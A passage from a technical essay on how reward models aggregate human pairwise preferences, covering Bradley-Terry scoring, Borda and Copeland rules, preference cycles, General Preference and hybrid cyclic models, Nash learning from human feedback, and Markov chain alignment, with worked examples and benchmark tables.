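where $p_{ij}$ is the win probability that the scores predict. Each bracket is best when $p_{ij} = P_{ij}$. If one set of scores achieves this on every pair, it is the best fit whatever the $q_{ij}$ are, and the choice of pairs affects only precision. If no set of scores does, the $q_{ij}$ determine which pairs the scores fit well and which they fit badly. Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't change that.

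If the C–A pair in the running example had 50 votes instead of 10, with the same win rate, C would win 30–20. A would then have 28 wins in 60 votes and C would have 32. The Bradley-Terry scores would be −0.073 for A, 0 for B and 0.073 for C, which reverses the ranking. With 30 votes on that pair, all three scores would be exactly zero.

Giving the extra votes to a different pair produces yet another order:

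| Pair with 50 votes (the others have 10) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.272 | 0 | −0.272 | A, B, C |
| A–B | 1.025 | 0 | 0.080 | A, C, B |
| B–C | −0.080 | 0 | −1.025 | B, A, C |
| C–A | −0.073 | 0 | 0.073 | C, B, A |

Any of the three responses can come first without anyone changing their mind.

Least squares weighted by label count also reverses the ranking, giving A, B and C scores of −0.058, 0 and 0.058 when C–A has 50 votes. The scores from unweighted log least squares don't change, but they still depend on which pairs have any votes. If nobody had compared A with B, that method would rank the responses B, C, A.

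This matters for datasets in which some pairs get more labels than others, for example because developers sent disputed pairs to more people or used adaptive pairing. If the preferences don't fit one set of scores, part of the ranking comes from the developers' choice of pairs. Developers can check for this by refitting the scores with each vote divided by the number of votes on its pair, so that every pair counts equally. In the example, this gives 0.272, 0 and −0.272 again. The refit isn't always better, because it gives a pair with one vote as much influence as a pair with a hundred. But if the two fits order two responses differently, developers shouldn't rely on either order.

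### When scores follow the average win rate

With equal votes on every pair, the scores do have a clear meaning. An item's Borda score is its average win rate against the other items, and Bradley-Terry then ranks items in exactly that order. The fit requires each item's expected wins to equal its observed wins. If we also count a draw between each item and itself, the condition for item $i$ becomes

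$$\sum_{j} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \tfrac12 + \sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij} .$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $s_i$ for every item, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) extends this to some designs where pairs get unequal numbers of votes. Suppose we draw both items in each comparison independently from a pool in which item $i$ has share $q_i$, so each pair's share of the votes is proportional to $q_i q_j$. Bradley-Terry then ranks items by their average win rate against the pool, again counting an item's comparison with itself as a draw.

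With three items, any vote counts can be treated as if the pairs were drawn at random from a pool containing copies of each item. Ten votes on A–B, ten on B–C and 50 on C–A correspond to a pool of five As, one B and five Cs. Against that pool, A wins 48.2% of the time, B 50% and C 51.8%, which is why C comes first.

The ranking depends on which responses are in the pool, even if every pair gets the same number of votes. Suppose the running example also included a near-copy of C, with the same win rates as C against A and B and a 50–50 split against C itself. B would then win 60% on average, A 53% and C 43%, which puts B ahead of A even though no vote between the original three has changed. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, adding a response could not change the order of the others. For reward models, the pool consists of responses a language model wrote for people to compare. A later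 version of that language model that writes more responses like C could therefore change the ranking even if people's preferences stay the same.

### Averaging over people who disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) apply the Borda result to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or passing mood. They prove that preference learning with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda scores, averaged over the hidden context. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. A small penalty on large scores keeps the solution finite and doesn't affect the order.

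They also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile among all the responses, taken across annotators (or contexts). Because only rank counts, a response that someone needs badly gets no more credit than one they like slightly better than the runner-up. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to mention Pell Grants less often because most of its annotators are too well off to need this American aid for low-income students.

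A response with the highest Borda score can lose a majority vote. Suppose ten people compare responses X, Y and Z, and prefer X to Y by 6–4, X to Z by 6–4 and Y to Z by 9–1. There is no cycle, and X beats both others. But Y has 13 wins in total and X has 12, so Bradley-Terry puts Y ahead of X by 0.146. Unweighted log least squares also puts Y first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues derive these win rates from assumed values. X is worth 10 to six of the people and 0 to the other four, Y is worth 3 to nine of them and 1 to the last, and Z is worth 2 to everyone. X has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for Y, but Bradley-Terry ranks Y first. If X were worth only 3.1 to its six supporters, every label would stay the same, but X's average would be 1.86 and Y would have the highest average. No method can distinguish these two cases using the labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove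 that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons, however many it is given. The Bradley-Terry order does match the order of average values when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response.

Borda scoring also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. All six of X's supporters prefer Y to Z. If two of them claimed the opposite, the vote for Y over Z would fall to 7–3, Y would have 11 wins, and X would come first.

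Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to test the effect of pooling labels. Annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, but the input to an ordinary reward model doesn't include which criterion they used. The researchers trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

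| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures, as we would expect from averaging two standards, but the test doesn't check whether the average follows the Borda rule exactly.

### Should a reward model respect majorities?

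Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, judges methods by whether they satisfy certain axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it must score higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

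Bradley-Terry provably fails both requirements when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as do many similar methods, including any that minimise a strictly convex loss.

Failing Pareto optimality sounds impossible for a method that counts votes, so it helps to see a case. The following one uses their construction with specific numbers. Six responses vary in detail and politeness:

| Response | Detail | Politeness |
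|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Sixty per cent of people like detail but care four times as much about politeness as about detail. The rest dislike detail and don't care about politeness. Response c′ is more polite and less detailed than c, so both groups prefer it, the first for its politeness and the second for having less detail. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of votes on all 15 pairs gives detail a weight of about 0.22 and politeness about 0.09. Politeness would need more than twice the weight of detail for c′ to score above c, so the reward model ranks c higher.

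This happens because c and c′ have nearly the same features. Ordering them correctly would barely reduce the loss, and the weights needed to do so would fit the votes between the a, b and c groups much worse.

How much this matters in practice depends on the restriction to fixed features. With a separate score for each response and equal votes on every pair, Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score. Training the whole network instead of just its last layer is somewhere between these two cases. The reversal in the example is also tiny, since the reward model gives c′ a 49.6% chance of beating c, but it violates the axiom just as a large reversal would.

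The majority criterion is harder to satisfy. Bradley-Terry violates it in the X, Y, Z example with unrestricted scores and equal votes. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is a fault. Four out of ten people rank X last, and none rank Y last, so a developer who wants responses that most people find acceptable might prefer Y.

Ge and colleagues propose an alternative based on the Copeland score, which is the number of other responses that a response beats by majority. Their method gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some choice of feature weights could rank first. It fills the remaining places the same way and considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. It satisfies both axioms and ranks a response first whenever a majority of people do.

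The work is theoretical, and its model assumes that every person ranks all the responses. The method needs only the majority preference on each pair and the unanimous preferences, which developers could estimate by sampling. It ignores margins, so 51–49 counts as much as 99–1, and it fixes only an order, so the gaps between scores have no meaning. It also helps little with cycles. In the running example, A, B and C each beat one other response, so their Copeland scores tie. Micha (2025), one of the original researchers, argues in a short paper with the same title, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. That argument is strongest when a majority order exists and Bradley-Terry fails to reproduce it.

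### Does having one label per pair solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well if its reward models violate such basic criteria. They answer that developers rarely collect more than one label per pair. If every pair of responses has exactly one label, a response's total wins are also its Copeland score. Bradley-Terry ranks by total wins when every pair has the same number of labels, so in this case it finds the majority order whenever one exists.

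The theorem is correct, but the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. In the X, Y, Z example, three labels from random people would reproduce the order X, Y, Z only 32% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.9$). The reward model would follow the recorded labels, but at least one of them would usually differ from what most people prefer.

A reward model also combines labels across prompts, as in the earlier example of thirty prompts with one label each. If X, Y and Z are response styles and the labels split 6–4, 6–4 and 9–1, a reward model that can distinguish responses only by style again ranks Y first. One label per pair therefore guarantees the majority order only if the model can score each prompt's responses separately.

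The assumption also requires a label on every pair, but many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Xiao and colleagues point to InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time. These rankings label every pair, but they don't contain the cycles that the theorem allows. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of saving money on labels.

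For pairs with several labels, they propose a method called Copeland RLHF, which replaces the votes with one label for the majority's choice before training. If scores are unrestricted and each person gives a full ranking, the method satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' axioms. It ranks X first in the X, Y, Z example. But Ge and colleagues had already proved that with fixed features, no method that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality.

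Majority labels can also turn a small change in the votes into a large change in the scores. In the running example, they give A, B and C one win each, so all three scores are equal. If one voter switched from C to A, the A–C pair would be tied at 5–5 and drop out of the training data. The two remaining labels would put A above B and B above C, and fitting them would widen both gaps without limit. Under ordinary Bradley-Terry, the same switch would only increase A's lead over C from 0.543 to about 0.83.

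### How well do single scores work when the model is wrong?

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, seven from games and one from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two language models' answers. They split each dataset in half and used one half to construct two extra variables for each match. If the model were true, these variables wouldn't help explain the results in the other half. They did help, so the researchers rejected the model on all eight datasets.

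The first test on the Chatbot Arena data found no evidence against the model. A second test, using different variables designed to capture patterns that a single score can't express, rejected it (p = 0.001). With nearly 1.5 million votes on 129 language models, even a small departure from the model would be detectable, so the rejection doesn't show that the scores are badly wrong.

How well a method predicts results is a better guide to how much the misfit matters. Tang and colleagues compared methods that keep one main score per player with two that allow cycles. Elo, which comes from chess, is the best known of the single-score methods. After each game, it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is more surprising. Of the two methods that allow cycles, one gives each player several numbers and the other estimates every pair's win rate separately. The researchers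 measured each method's average log loss in predicting the next result. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% gives 0.693.

| Dataset | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

A single-score method did best on every dataset except Hearthstone, a card game with data on 27 deck types and about 4,600 games per deck. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. One is the error that remains even with the best possible parameters, and the other is the error from learning those parameters from limited data. Flexible models reduce the first but increase the second. In their simulations, too, single scores predicted well when each player had few games, and richer models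 could predict better as the number of games grew.

By that reasoning, single scores should suit sparse labels on AI responses, even though the Bradley-Terry model is probably false for them. But a method can predict common pairs well and still order other pairs wrongly. Tang and colleagues show this with five players whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent, so the order is clear. Bradley-Terry recovers it if every pair plays equally often.

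Suppose instead that only the pairs 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5 play. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of games. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, but the two never play. They are linked only through player 4, who loses to player 2 in 70% of games and beats player 5 in 51%. The fitted scores are 0.89 for player 2 and 4.60 for player 3, although player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games.

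More data on the same four pairs would not help. With 10,000 simulated games, the intervals around the two scores were 0.72 to 1.17 and 4.18 to 4.68, so the wrong order looked certain. The four pairs also form a spanning tree, so the scores fit every observed win rate perfectly and no test of inconsistency could detect the problem. Comparing players 2 and 3 directly would reveal it.

### Deleting or repairing contradictory labels

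Removing the labels that cause a cycle makes the data fit better, and if those labels were slips, it also makes the scores more accurate. If they reflect real preferences, the scores describe fewer people than before. In the running example, the obvious candidates are the votes on C–A, since that pair has the weakest majority:

| Treatment of the C–A votes | A's Bradley-Terry lead over C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
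|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten | 0.54 | 63% |
| Drop all ten | 2.77 | 94% |
| Delete the six for C | 3.02 | 95% |
| Reverse the six for C | 3.27 | 96% |

Each repair makes A's lead over C at least five times as large, even though most people chose C over A. Dropping the whole pair leaves a perfect fit, so the data would look better on measures of inconsistency. In RLHF, the larger gap would also push the language model much harder towards A.

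In the Condorcet example, reversing the majority for C over A makes the group's order A, B, C. This is the first annotator's ranking, and it discards the other two annotators' preference for C over A. Reversing a different majority would produce another annotator's ranking, and nothing in the labels justifies choosing one of the three rankings over the others.

Replacing votes with majority labels applies the same rule to every pair, but it discards the minority votes, which are eight of the 30 in the running example. Xiao and colleagues raise the same concern about language models. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, a model that always gives the first never produces the response that the 40% prefer, so they suggest generating the two responses in those proportions. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores can support this because a 6–4 vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1, but majority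 relabelling loses those odds by making the vote look unanimous.

Deleting a label is therefore easiest to defend when there is evidence of a mistake beyond the contradiction, such as an annotator who gives a different answer when asked again. Otherwise, it is worth looking for a difference between the labels that the dataset doesn't record. In the helpfulness and harmlessness data, many apparent contradictions come from asking annotators two different questions. A developer who records which question each label answers can train a separate reward model for each question and keep every label. Someone then has to decide how much each standard should count, but that decision is at least explicit, whereas when the labels are pooled, the weighting depends on how many there are of each kind.

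## When should a single score be given up?

Separate reward models help only when developers know what distinguishes the conflicting labels. If they don't, they can use a model that predicts the votes on each pair without first putting the responses in order. (Counting results over spanning trees also keeps the conflict visible, but it doesn't predict votes.)

The most direct alternative to a single score is a network that reads two responses together and outputs the chance that the first one wins. It can represent any cycle. But comparing every pair among 500 responses takes 124,750 runs, whereas a reward model needs 500, and a response's predicted chance of winning can change when the two responses swap places.

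### Responses as points in a plane

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model (GPM). The network reads each response once and outputs a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, response $i$ is a point $(x_i, y_i)$ at distance $\ell_i$ and angle $\theta_i$ from the origin, and the predicted log-odds of $i$ over $j$ are

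$$s_{ij} = y_i x_j - x_i y_j = \ell_i \ell_j \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j) .$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ only changes the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has $x = 1$, so all the points lie on one vertical line and the formula becomes $y_i - y_j$.

The running example fits exactly with A at $(-0.146, 1.386)$, B at $(1, 0)$ and C at $(-0.146, -1.386)$. The log-odds are 1.386 for A over B, 1.386 for B over C, and $2 \times 0.146 \times 1.386 = 0.405$ for C over A. If the votes had been consistent, A and C would be on the vertical line through B. The cycle puts them on the opposite side of the origin from B, so the three points surround the origin. A cycle with equal majorities puts the points 120 degrees apart.

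With more dimensions, the model adds up several such planes. Zhang and colleagues fix the length of the vectors at 1 and weight each plane according to the prompt. They prove that with enough dimensions the model can represent any table of log-odds. This is a limited advantage, because the model can also represent any noise. Two dimensions are enough to fit every possible vote on three responses.

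### Results on cycles and on ordinary benchmarks

To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They picked sets of three responses in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A when the criterion changes again. On the four resulting datasets, GPM correctly predicted 100% of the preferences. Bradley-Terry predicted 50% on one and about 62% on the other three.

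Any single score must get at least one label wrong in each three-way cycle, so the maximum accuracy is 67%. A Bradley-Terry result of 62% is close to that, though the paper's abstract compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. The test was also easy for GPM, which trained for 50 passes over at most 363 instances and was tested on pairs from the same prompts as the training pairs. These cycles exist because the criterion changes and isn't included in the model's input, so a separate reward model for each criterion would fit them too.

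RewardBench is a more ordinary test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% with Bradley-Terry to 82.3% with GPM when the base model was Gemma 2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% when it was Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt has one better and one worse response, so a single score could rank every pair correctly. Cycles in the test data therefore can't explain the gains.

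Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a language model over three rounds. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, training with GPM gave higher win rates throughout, but also longer responses. GPM's length-corrected win rates were lower than Bradley-Terry's in every comparison in the second and third rounds. In one of these comparisons, its responses were 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but it may just have rated longer responses more highly.

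### A score plus a cyclic term

Two dimensions can't represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three of its members. To beat them all, the fourth response would need the other points to lie within half a turn on one side of it, but points that form a cycle surround the origin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary score:

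$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j .$$

Here $r_i$ is the score, $v_i$ is a vector as in GPM, and $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. This is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). It has the same form as the HodgeRank decomposition, with a network computing both parts. In the running example, the least squares scores of 0.327, 0 and −0.327 go into $r$, and three vectors 120 degrees apart supply the remaining 1.059 on each pair. A fourth response can beat all three if its $r$ is high enough.

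GPM can also represent a cycle together with a dominant response if it has four dimensions, as a construction by Huang and colleagues shows. They claim that for any fixed number of dimensions some cycle leaves no room for a dominant response, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and their own construction handles the same cycle. The case for HRC is therefore that it needs fewer numbers and learns more easily. On synthetic data with a cycle and a dominant response, HRC found the dominant response faster than four-dimensional GPM and ended up more accurate.

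The split between $r_i$ and the cyclic term has a clear meaning only if the vectors $v_i$ average to zero. Otherwise, part of the ordinary ranking ends up in the cyclic term, and $r_i$ isn't the response's full score. In a trained model the average was about $(0.13, -0.51)$, which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. We can fix this by subtracting the average vector from each $v_i$ and moving the difference into $r_i$, without changing any prediction.

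Huang and colleagues retrained all three models on the same data. They also used RewardBench 2, in which the model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the best result for each type of model:

| Test and base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, 2024 results | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, 2026 results | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
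| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 results | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 results | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B, 2026 results | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 results | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

GPM's lead of 7.4 points on Gemma 2B shrank to 1.2, mainly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model was much better. On RewardBench 2, HRC beat the better of the other two models by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Minor design choices have effects about as large as these gains. For example, removing the fixed vector length from the larger Llama version of HRC raised its average from 70.67% to 71.25%, which is higher than any result in the table for that test. With Llama, HRC's lead on questions with several correct answers, which Huang and colleagues also emphasise, seems to be one question, because the percentages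 there are all multiples of 1/102.

They then trained language models in three rounds, changing the weights of the two parts of HRC each round. In round $t$, the score had weight $1 + 1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic term had weight $1 - 1/\sqrt t$, which is 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With Gemma as the preference model, the final length-corrected win rate was 44.75%, compared with 43.00% for HRC with fixed weights and 40.08% for Bradley-Terry. Because the best result came from training mostly on the ordinary score, it is weak evidence that cycles matter.

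### Low-rank tables for many items

Statisticians have a related method for games and tournaments, where each item has its own parameters and there is no text to read. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimate the whole table $M$ of log-odds by maximum likelihood, subject to

$$M = -M^\top, \qquad \lVert M \rVert_* \le C_n n .$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert M \rVert_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values. Limiting it favours tables that a few patterns can explain, such as overall strength plus one or two matchups between styles. The number $C_n$ sets how much complexity to allow. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

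Their guarantee bounds the average squared error of the estimated win probabilities. If each pair has about the same chance $p$ of being compared, and at most a fixed number of times, this error is at most of order $C_n/\sqrt{pn}$ with high probability. Lee and Chen prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Each item has roughly $pn$ opponents, so halving the bound takes four times as many. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the squared error of its scores shrinks like $1/(pn)$, so halving it takes only twice as many.

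A table comparing three items has rank at most 2, so a low-rank assumption rules nothing out for a prompt with three responses. The method suits large pools, such as a hundred language models in an arena.

Lee and Chen tested it on professional tennis and the computer game StarCraft II. They report that it predicted better than Bradley-Terry in intransitive settings and performed robustly where transitivity largely holds. In their best model for StarCraft II, more than 70% of triples violated stochastic transitivity. A triple can do so without being a cycle, because the condition also requires a stronger player to do at least as well as a weaker one against every third player. The votes on X, Y and Z in the previous section contain no cycle but violate the condition, because X beats Y but Z does better against X than against Y. A table of random log-odds would violate the condition in 75%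 of triples, so noise in the estimates could account for some of the 70%. Tang and colleagues also used StarCraft data and found that single scores predicted those results best.

The finished table doesn't contain a ranking. To pick the top items, Lee and Chen go back to scoring each item by its average strength against a chosen set of others.

### What to train towards when nothing is best

With single scores, training has an obvious target, which is the response with the highest score. In a cycle, every response loses to another one. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, looks for a policy instead, meaning a probability for each possible response. It solves

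$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi') ,$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a response drawn from $\pi$ beats one drawn from $\pi'$. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than 50%. A policy that does guarantee 50% doesn't lose to any other policy on average.

Take the vote shares in the running example as the true preferences. A policy that always gives A loses 60% of the time to one that always gives C. The solution is to give A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7. Against a rival that always gives A, this policy wins

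$$\tfrac37(0.5) + \tfrac17(0.2) + \tfrac37(0.6) = 0.5$$

of the time, counting A against itself as a draw. The same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C, and therefore against any mixture. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's is small because A and C nearly tie.

The solution is sensitive to close votes. If two of the ten people who compared C and A switched to A, A would beat both other responses, and the best policy would give A 100% of the time instead of 43%. A's Bradley-Terry score, by contrast, would change smoothly.

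Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, with no ties and no penalty for moving away from the original model, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others by a majority. So it doesn't always protect minorities. With X, Y and Z, it always gives X, which four out of ten people rank last. The researchers also prove that a response that beats all the others becomes rare as a fixed panel ranks more responses. With three annotators and $n$ responses, the chance of having one falls only like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and it is still 94% with three equally popular responses.

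In practice, training approaches the solution in rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's score is its average log-odds against the others. Training makes responses with high scores more likely. Each round therefore still uses one score per response, but the scores change with the policy. If A, B and C are equally likely at first, A has the highest score, 0.327. Once A makes up 80% of responses and B and C 10% each, C has the highest score (0.186, against 0.098 for A), and training shifts the policy back towards C. The convergence guarantees of Zhang and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues apply to the average of the policies from all rounds, not to the last policy.

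### A Markov chain over responses

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, start from the response the user already has. Given a response $x$, the method draws a new response $y$ with probability

$$P(x, y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{U(x,y)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the original language model and $U(x,y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $x$. Repeating the step gives a Markov chain, whose long-run proportions are the trained policy. If $U$ is the log-odds and the three responses start out equally likely, a step from A in the running example goes to C 55% of the time, stays at A 36% of the time, and goes to B 9% of the time.

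The chain settles faster when the labels are more consistent, and in one step when they are fully consistent. The speed depends on the largest error that remains after subtracting the best-fitting scores. In the running example that error is 1.059, so the distance to the long-run proportions shrinks by at least 12% per step.

Koriyama and Liang also prove that the chain, Nash learning with the usual penalty, and training on a single score nearly agree when the cyclic part is small. The chain and Nash learning are then even closer to each other than to the single score. The running example has a large cyclic part, so the differences are easier to see. The table gives the percentages of A, B and C for two penalty strengths, with log-odds as the measure of preference:

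| Method | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score (row averages) | 45, 32, 23 | 96, 4, 0 |
| Nash learning | 45, 27, 28 | 47, 13, 40 |
| Markov chain | 41, 30, 29 | 34, 33, 33 |

With the strong penalty, the choice of method hardly matters, even here. With the weak penalty, the single score nearly always gives A, Nash learning divides most of its responses between A and C, and the chain keeps moving around the cycle.

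The evidence for the chain is theoretical, apart from a simulation with 20 items in which it nearly matched Nash learning. Koriyama and Liang also argue that users can keep stepping until they like the result. In the Condorcet example with three annotators, an annotator needs three draws on average to see their favourite response under the Nash policy, but two if each step moves to the response that beats the current one. Showing the three responses in random order without repeats would also take two on average. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the method needs a generator that takes the current response as input.

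### Reasons to keep the single score

Giving up the single score makes every prediction noisier. In a complete table of $n$ responses, least squares scores reduce the variance of a pair's estimated log-odds from $\sigma^2$, for the pair's own votes, to $2\sigma^2/n$. But the scores miss by the amount $c$ that no scores can fit, so the pair's own votes predict better if

$$c^2 > \left(1 - \tfrac2n\right)\sigma^2 .$$

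For ten closely matched responses with ten votes per pair, $c$ has to exceed about 0.57, which would turn an even pair into a 64–36 split. With 100 votes per pair, 0.18 is enough, which corresponds to a 54–46 split. GPM and HRC share parameters across responses, so they are less noisy than separate estimates for each pair, but the same trade-off applies.

Extra outputs can also help a network learn an ordinary ranking, so we can't tell from the benchmark gains alone whether giving up a single score is worthwhile. A fairer comparison would give a Bradley-Terry model the same number of extra parameters, still have it produce one score, and test both models on new preference cycles as well as ordinary pairs.

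Single scores are also easier to check and use. A developer can sort responses by score and read the top ones to see whether the reward model favours length or flattery. With a cyclic model, a response can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with, so the developer has to inspect pairs. Picking the best of 500 responses also requires an extra rule, such as choosing the one with the highest average score against the other 499, and adding or removing other responses can then change which one is chosen.

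### Evidence that would justify the change

We searched for measurements of cycles in human comparisons of AI responses and found none, so the case for cyclic models currently rests on constructed data. To show that people's preferences contain cycles, researchers would first have to find cycles in one set of votes and then confirm them with new people, because a search through many triples of responses will find some by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting each majority in a cycle with a one-sided 5% test, they would need about 150 votes if the preference is 60–40 and about 600 if it is 55–45.

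The cycle should also persist when researchers randomize the presentation order, change the wording slightly or repeat the comparisons some days later. If it disappears when they separate the labels by criterion or user group, separate reward models are simpler than a cyclic model, provided the developer knows which criterion or group applies when the system is in use. If the developer does not know, a cyclic model may still be useful.

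Even a confirmed cycle may be too small to matter. Before replacing the reward model, a developer can train one policy on the single score and another on the cyclic model, both with the intended penalty, and ask new people to compare the two policies' responses. If people don't prefer the second policy's responses, the single score is good enough for that use.
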